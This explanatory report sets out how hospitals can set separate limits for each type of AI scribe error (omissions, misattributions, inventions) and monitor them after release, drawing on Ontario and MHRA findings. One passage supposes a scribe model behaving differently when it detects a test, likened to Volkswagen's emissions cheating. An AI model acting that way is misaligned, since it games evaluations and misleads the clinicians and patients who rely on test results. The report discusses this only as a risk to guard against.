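Separate limits for each error type can take the check into account. Suppose the hospital allots 4 of its 12 units to each type. After checking, an average missed-evidence error leaves 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 units, so the limit for that type is 4/0.16 = 25 errors. The same calculation gives limits of 22 misattributed and 100 invented errors. Under these limits, the hospital would accept B and reject A.

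These limits are still stricter than the limit on uncaught harm. A system with 40 missed errors and no others would break the first limit while leaving only 6.4 units of uncaught harm. However, the hospital can use these limits to show the vendor which errors to reduce.

### How fragile the choice is

A and B make the same number of misattributions, so which system is safer depends on the other two error types. With these catch rates, B is safer unless an average invention does more than eight times as much harm as an average omission. The scribe studies by Asgari and colleagues and by Draper and colleagues suggest ratios of only about 2.6 and 3.5.

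Whether each system passes is less certain than which one is better:

| Harm grade, missed | Harm grade, invented | Uncaught harm, A | Uncaught harm, B | Admitted at 12 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 14.0 | 9.2 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 9.2 | 7.6 | Both |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 | Both |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | Neither |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 10.4 | 11.2 | Both |

Misattribution also affects whether a system meets the threshold, even though it doesn't affect the ranking. Doubling its harm grade to 0.6 adds 3.6 units to each system, so B fails along with A. This is a problem because researchers have measured the harm of misattribution less than that of any other error type.

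The ranking is more sensitive to the catch rates. If the check catches 60% of inventions instead of 90%, the two systems tie at 16.4 units. If it catches 30% of every type, A is ahead again, with 18.2 units to B's 23.8. A hospital with a limited budget should therefore probably measure its catch rates before it refines its harm grades.

### A total score in Ontario

Ontario's purchasing of AI scribes shows what can happen when a total score has no minimums for its parts. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 scribes for health care providers to buy. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that a vendor needed 371 of 530 points. A domestic presence in Ontario was worth up to 159 points and accuracy at most 20, so a scribe could score zero for accuracy and still be approved.

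The agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings. Nine of the 20 approved scribes invented information, including "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording.

This total is worse than an error rate because a vendor can make up for inaccurate notes by having a local office. But an error rate without separate limits for each type of error similarly lets fewer errors of one type offset more errors of another. The auditor recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a minimum passing score.

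Ontario also relied on doctors to review the notes. They had guidelines for doing this, but the software didn't make them confirm that they had done it.

### A sample threshold

A usable threshold has to specify the check as well as the limits. This one applies the harm grades and catch rates from the illustration to a scribe:

| Part | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Use | Drafts of notes for routine outpatient visits, by one named version of the scribe |
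| Check | A program compares each statement with the recording, and a clinician approves each note. In a test with planted errors, they catch at least 20% of missed, 40% of misattributed and 90% of invented evidence |
| Limit per type | 30 missed, 30 misattributed and 80 invented errors per 1,000 notes |
| Overall ceiling | 120 errors per 1,000 notes, including any that fit no type |
| Sample | 2,000 notes. The scribe passes with at most 47 missed, 47 misattributed and 138 invented errors, and at most 214 in total |
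| If the scribe breaks a limit | The hospital doesn't release it, or stops using it for these visits, until a corrected version passes on a new sample |
| If a catch rate is too low | The hospital suspends automatic drafting until it has improved the check or recalculated the limits |

The maximums in the sample are lower than the limits because the count varies by chance. A scribe with a true rate of exactly 30 missed facts per 1,000 notes would miss 60 in 2,000 on average, and would have less than a 5% chance of missing 47 or fewer. A count of 47 or fewer is therefore fairly good evidence that a scribe's true rate is below the limit.

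System B's true rates are all within the limits, but it would pass this test only about 70% of the time. With 4,000 notes and maximums recalculated in the same way, it would pass more than 95% of the time. Both figures assume that errors are independent, but in practice several errors often come from one difficult consultation, so the hospital would need more notes.

The limit of 80 inventions is defensible only if the check catches 90% of them. At a catch rate of 60%, those 80 inventions would leave 12.8 units of harm instead of 3.2. The scribe should therefore be suspended if the check weakens, even if the scribe hasn't changed.

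The overall ceiling adds little protection against harm. A scribe at all three separate limits would leave 13.4 units of harm, and the ceiling reduces that worst case to 12.6. The ceiling is more useful for covering errors that nobody can classify, and for keeping corrections few enough that clinicians continue to read carefully.

The hospital could also add an automatic fail for any missing drug allergy. But by the rule of three, even if none of 2,000 notes omitted an allergy, the true rate of omissions could still be 0.15%.

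### When tests don't predict use

All of these calculations assume that the scribe will make about as many errors of each type in use as in testing, that those errors will be about as harmful, and that checkers will notice them about as often.

The Ontario test gave little reason to believe this. Two recordings can't represent a province's patients, and the vendors generated their notes offline. They had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but the auditor warned that they could have processed the recordings several times. If a scribe makes a serious error in half of its attempts, a vendor that runs it five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one note without that error. The auditor recommended live demonstrations, which would stop vendors from choosing among several notes, but two recordings would still not be representative.

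A system can also make errors more often in some cases than in others. Suppose a scribe leaves an important fact out of 20% of notes from visits with an interpreter and 1% of all other notes. A test without interpreters would show a rate of 1%, but in a clinic where 30% of visits need an interpreter, the real rate would be 6.7%. Testing thousands more English-speaking patients would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong figure. The hospital needs to sample both kinds of visit and apply the limits to each.

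Selective errors are worse when they concentrate on important facts. In the illustration, system B's 20 missed facts have a mean harm grade of 0.2. If all of them had a grade of 1, B would leave 22 units of uncaught harm instead of 9.2, with the same number of errors of each type. The Ontario scribes' trouble with mental health details may be selective omission, but the auditor doesn't report how often they missed other details.

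The hardest case is a system that behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A vendor could similarly send test recordings to a slower, more careful model. A model might also recognise a scripted consultation from the way the actors speak and handle it differently, even if nobody planned this. A larger sample does not help in these cases, because the confidence limit applies only to the system's behaviour when it detects a test.

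A hospital can make the test harder to recognise by running the scribe on real visits, with patients' consent, while clinicians keep writing their own notes. It can also mix in recordings with known facts without telling the vendor which they are. NHS England allows pilots of up to four months, which could provide such a sample. Even this may miss a rare trigger. If one consultation in 10,000 triggers the dangerous behaviour, a sample of 2,000 has only an 18% chance of including one.

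The results also apply only to the version the hospital tested. In their July letter, NHS England and the MHRA therefore ask for contracts that let hospitals monitor performance and address new risks whenever the supplier updates the AI model.

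## Monitoring errors by type after release

After release, a hospital can keep checking a sample of its scribe's notes every month. If it records only the total number of errors, it can miss a large change. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 notes a month and find these errors:

| | Missed | Misattributed | Invented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Second month | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

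A chi-square test compares the counts with those the hospital would expect if the mix had stayed the same. Over the two months, 50% of the errors were missed, 20% misattributed and 30% invented, so the expected counts for each month are 50, 20 and 30. With O for the observed counts and E for the expected ones,

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} = 2 \times \frac{10^2}{50} + 0 + 2 \times \frac{10^2}{30} \approx 10.7$$

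Three types and two months give two degrees of freedom, so a difference this large would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time.

The test shows that something changed, and the cause could be an update, a new note template or a new reviewer. It does not show that the scribe became more dangerous. With the harm grades and catch rates from the example of systems A and B, uncaught harm falls from 14.0 to 11.6 units. If nobody checks the notes, uncaught harm rises from 26 to 30 units.

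The test also cannot detect a doubling of errors of every type, because the mix stays the same, so the hospital still needs to track the total number of errors. With a tenth as many errors, the same change in mix gives a p-value of 0.59. If each consultation that has errors produces three of the same type, the evidence is only a third as strong, and the p-value rises from 0.005 to about 0.17.

### Charts for common and rare errors

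A control chart tracks each count against its average during a period when the scribe worked acceptably. If errors are independent and the average is μ, the standard deviation is about √μ, and the usual limits are μ ± 3√μ. With the first month's figures as the averages, only one of the four charts signals in the second month:

| | Average | Limits | Second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 60 | 37 to 83 | 40 |
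| Misattributed | 20 | 7 to 33 | 20 |
| Invented | 20 | 7 to 33 | **40** |
| Total | 100 | 70 to 130 | 100 |

More charts mean more false alarms. A single chart with these limits gives a false alarm about every 370 points, and three independent charts together give one about every 124. If the charts are monthly, that is about one every ten years, but a hospital that runs three charts for each of ten clinics should expect one about every 13 months. Widening the limits from 3 to 3.3 standard deviations from the average brings the rate for three charts down to about that of one, and raises the upper limit for inventions only from about 33 to 35.

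Control charts work poorly for rare errors. Suppose the hospital usually finds one missing drug allergy a month. The chart's upper limit is then four, so it signals only in a month with five or more. If the true rate doubles, the chart takes 19 months on average to signal.

A cumulative-sum chart is faster because it carries small excesses forward. If $x_t$ is the count in month t, the running score is

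$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

The hospital sets k at 1.5, between the acceptable rate and the rate it wants to detect, and investigates when the score reaches 4. If the monthly counts are 1, 2, 2, 3, 2 and 3, the scores are 0, 0.5, 1, 2.5, 3 and 4.5. The hospital therefore investigates in the sixth month, although no month had more than three missing allergies. On average, the chart detects a doubling of the rate in seven or eight months and gives a false alarm about every ten years. Three such charts would together give a false alarm every three or four years.

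The charts should compare new notes with those from the time of release, not with last month's. If inventions rise from 20 to 40 over ten months, no single month looks unusual beside the one before. The MHRA tests how its rules work for medical AI in a programme called the AI Airlock. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants strongly agreed that many small updates can together change a product's risk.

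### A separate sample for each type

A reviewer can find inventions by sampling statements from the notes and looking for support in the recordings. The same sample can reveal misattributions if the reviewer also checks whom each statement is about. But it can't reveal an omission, such as a missing allergy, because the note has no statement about it to sample. To find omissions, the reviewer has to list the important facts from the recording and then look for them in the note.

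Checking for omissions takes longer than checking for inventions. If checking a note's statements takes 3 minutes and listing the facts from a recording takes 12, a monthly sample of 200 notes needs 10 hours for inventions and 40 for omissions. Automation helps more with inventions. Fox and colleagues cite a checker that, when given the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. For omissions, the four-step pipeline can at least show reviewers where to look, once the hospital has set the cut-off on its own notes. Fox and colleagues report that, of the real notes with a confirmed omission that the pipeline flagged, three quarters were flagged for the fact that was missing.

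Measuring misattribution may require oversampling visits where a third person is present. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians describe drafts that mixed up speakers when relatives, staff or interpreters were present. Suppose a hospital checks 200 notes from such visits and 200 from other visits, and finds misattributions in 12 of the first group and 2 of the second. If a fifth of all visits involve a third person, the estimated overall rate is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. Dividing 14 by 400 would overstate it at 3.5%.

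Choosing notes for review by a quality score can also bias the sample. In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), TORTUS AI describes its own scribe, which can send low-scoring notes to a human reviewer. If the score is precision, a note that omits an allergy but is otherwise correct scores 100% and never reaches the reviewer.

The scribe calculates both precision and recall, but the study reported only precision. A filter that removes or rewrites unsupported statements raised precision to 0.989 in real consultations. The filter could also have deleted true statements, which precision doesn't measure.

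### What users report

Complaints and incident reports cost less than sampling, but people can report only what they notice. Suppose an AI scribe makes 600 omissions, 200 misattributions and 200 inventions, and users report 2%, 10% and 20% of them, respectively. The hospital receives 12 reports of omissions, 20 of misattributions and 40 of inventions, so inventions make up 56% of the reports but only 20% of the errors.

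Those reporting rates are made up, and no study found so far measures the real ones for AI scribes. But the questions hospitals ask clearly affect which errors get reported. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, and a fifth of those said the hallucinations were frequent. The survey defined hallucinations as false or misleading content, which excludes omissions. The pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* asked physicians separately about accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and omissions were the most common concern. The physicians also rated each error's potential harm from 0 to 5. This took only modest work, since they assessed only about 5% of the pilot's 7,545 notes.

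Press coverage of the Ontario audit also emphasised invented information, although more of the approved scribes missed mental health details than invented information. One headline was *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, and Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) listed the inventions first among the findings. Journalists aren't users, so this is only weak evidence of what clinicians would report.

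Some American health systems now let staff flag AI in patient-safety reports, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Staff could also record on the same form whether something was missing, misattributed or invented, which would add little work. A better way to monitor these errors is to have clinicians review notes from their own visits that the hospital picks at random, as the medical group in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* did. Clinicians may notice omissions because they were present, though their memory of a visit will fade.

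British rules require manufacturers to monitor medical devices after release. But the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) acknowledges that these rules assume changes in performance are distinct and detectable, and that an identifiable incident usually triggers action. A rise from 20 to 40 inventions a month may happen without such an incident. The rules also don't cover scribes that only summarise.

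The report recommends that plans for monitoring human review cover the type and severity of possible errors as well as their frequency. One reason is that clinicians may check less carefully as they come to trust a product. A hospital can test for this by planting errors of each type again every few months.

### When the judge is the problem

Hospitals that use an LLM judge for monitoring also have to monitor the judge. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes a Philips test in which an LLM judge scored summaries of radiology reports for groundedness (whether the report supports the summary) and completeness. The judge tended to treat omissions as groundedness errors, while radiologists counted them against completeness. Two radiologists agreed with its groundedness scores in 109 of 140 assessments and with its completeness scores in 91.

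If the judge mislabels omissions as inventions, a rise in omissions could look like a rise in inventions, and the hospital might add the wrong check. Counting all errors together would avoid this confusion, as long as the judge detected the omissions.

NHS England found a different problem with Safe Summarisation, its tool for summarising hospital stays. According to the MHRA case studies, the team ran the same synthetic notes through the summariser and judge 500 times. Groundedness stayed at the maximum score, but completeness varied widely, so a chart of single completeness scores would mostly show noise. Averaging 25 runs would reduce the random variation to a fifth, but it wouldn't correct consistent errors by the judge.

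The team decided that its completeness score was inadequate and turned to 49 questions written with clinicians, such as whether the patient has any allergies. A model answers each question once from the original notes and once from the summary, and a program compares the answers. If only the notes contain an answer, the summary scores zero on that question.

In another test, the team added a new disease to the notes halfway through a four-week period, and the scores didn't change. This result suggests that the judge had no more information about the disease than the summariser, but also that the summariser could infer what it needed from the context. If the summaries were still good, there was no decline in quality for the judge to detect. The scores fell only after the team removed symptoms and other context from the notes.

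A hospital can tell a change in the scribe from a change in the judge by having the judge score the same set of notes with known errors every month. If those scores change, the judge has changed. A new instruction to the judge can alone change the error count several-fold, as it did in the scribe census.

The amount of text that clinicians change before approving a note is a useful second signal, but fewer edits can mean either that the notes have improved or that clinicians have stopped reading them carefully. Sorting the edits by type helps a little, since added facts suggest omissions and deleted facts suggest fabrications.

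### Matching the response to the signal

A signal on one chart rarely justifies withdrawing a scribe. The hospital can respond in stages, with triggers it has chosen in advance:

| Response | Trigger | When to end it |
|---|---|---|
| More sampling | A chart signals, or the mix test gives a p-value below 0.01 | The larger sample shows that every type is within its limit |
| An added check | The larger sample confirms that one type is over its limit, and a suitable check exists | A corrected version passes on new notes |
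| Restricted use | Most of the extra errors come from one kind of visit, such as those with interpreters | The scribe passes a test on that kind of visit |
| Withdrawal | Uncaught harm is over the limit in most kinds of visit, or a severe error can recur and no check reliably stops it | A corrected version passes the full release test |

Knowing the type of error matters most when the hospital adds a check. If inventions have risen, it can compare statements with the recording; if omissions have, it can look for missing facts using a list; and if misattributions have, it can ask clinicians to confirm who has each condition.

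The larger sample should consist of new notes. When a month triggers an alarm, its high number of errors is often partly due to chance, so the next month will tend to have fewer errors even if nobody has fixed anything.

Withdrawal can mean going back to an earlier version or to handwritten notes. NHS England's team considered both, and would choose a local or national suspension depending on whether the fix affects the whole system or only some users. Going back to an earlier version may be impossible if the company that supplies the underlying model has retired the old one.

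A hospital's ability to monitor errors also limits which updates it should accept without a new test. Delegates at the MHRA workshop thought that manufacturers shouldn't get advance approval for changes that nobody can adequately monitor. This could apply even to small changes in a prompt. In NHS England's tests, telling the model that it was a senior consultant physician was enough to raise the completeness score. A hospital that can't measure omissions couldn't tell whether a similar change had made them more common.

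### Reviewing a single severe error

Monitoring by type can be too slow for rare, severe errors, because splitting the errors leaves fewer events on each chart. Even the cumulative-sum chart takes seven or eight months to detect a doubling in missing allergies, and a patient could die in that time.

But a hospital can act on one severe error without knowing the error rate. In the Airlock pilot, the MHRA reports, AutoMedica investigated the cause of any hallucination that could affect diagnosis or treatment. The company makes a tool that answers doctors' questions from clinical guidelines. In one round of testing, the tool produced no such hallucinations and ChatGPT-4o, the comparison model, produced 23. The investigation traced eight of the 23 to incorrect guideline sources, which a count of hallucinations would not have shown.

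AutoMedica's rule covered only hallucinations. An early version of its tool had none in 413 tests but failed to answer 35 questions, while ChatGPT-4o answered all 80 questions it was given. The doctor could at least see those failures, unlike an allergy omitted from a note. Any scribe error that could seriously harm a patient should trigger a review, whatever its type.

The hospital could start a review by correcting the patient's record and saving the recording, the draft and the approved note. It can then run the recording through the scribe again, perhaps 50 times. If the error appears in ten of the runs, it will probably affect similar visits, and the hospital can restrict use that day. If the error never reappears, its chance per run could still be up to 6%, by the rule of three.

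Identifying the type of error requires that the recording still exist. TORTUS keeps the material it sets aside for review for at most 14 days. If a patient reacts to penicillin six weeks after the visit, it may be impossible to tell whether the scribe left out the allergy or the patient never mentioned it.

Single-event review also depends on somebody noticing the event, so, like complaints, it will tend to miss omissions. For a few critical facts, the hospital can check every note for omissions, not just a sample. A program could compare the allergies in each new note with those in the patient's record and flag any difference for the clinician to check. It would still miss an omitted allergy that the patient first mentioned at that visit, so the hospital would also need to keep sampling recordings.
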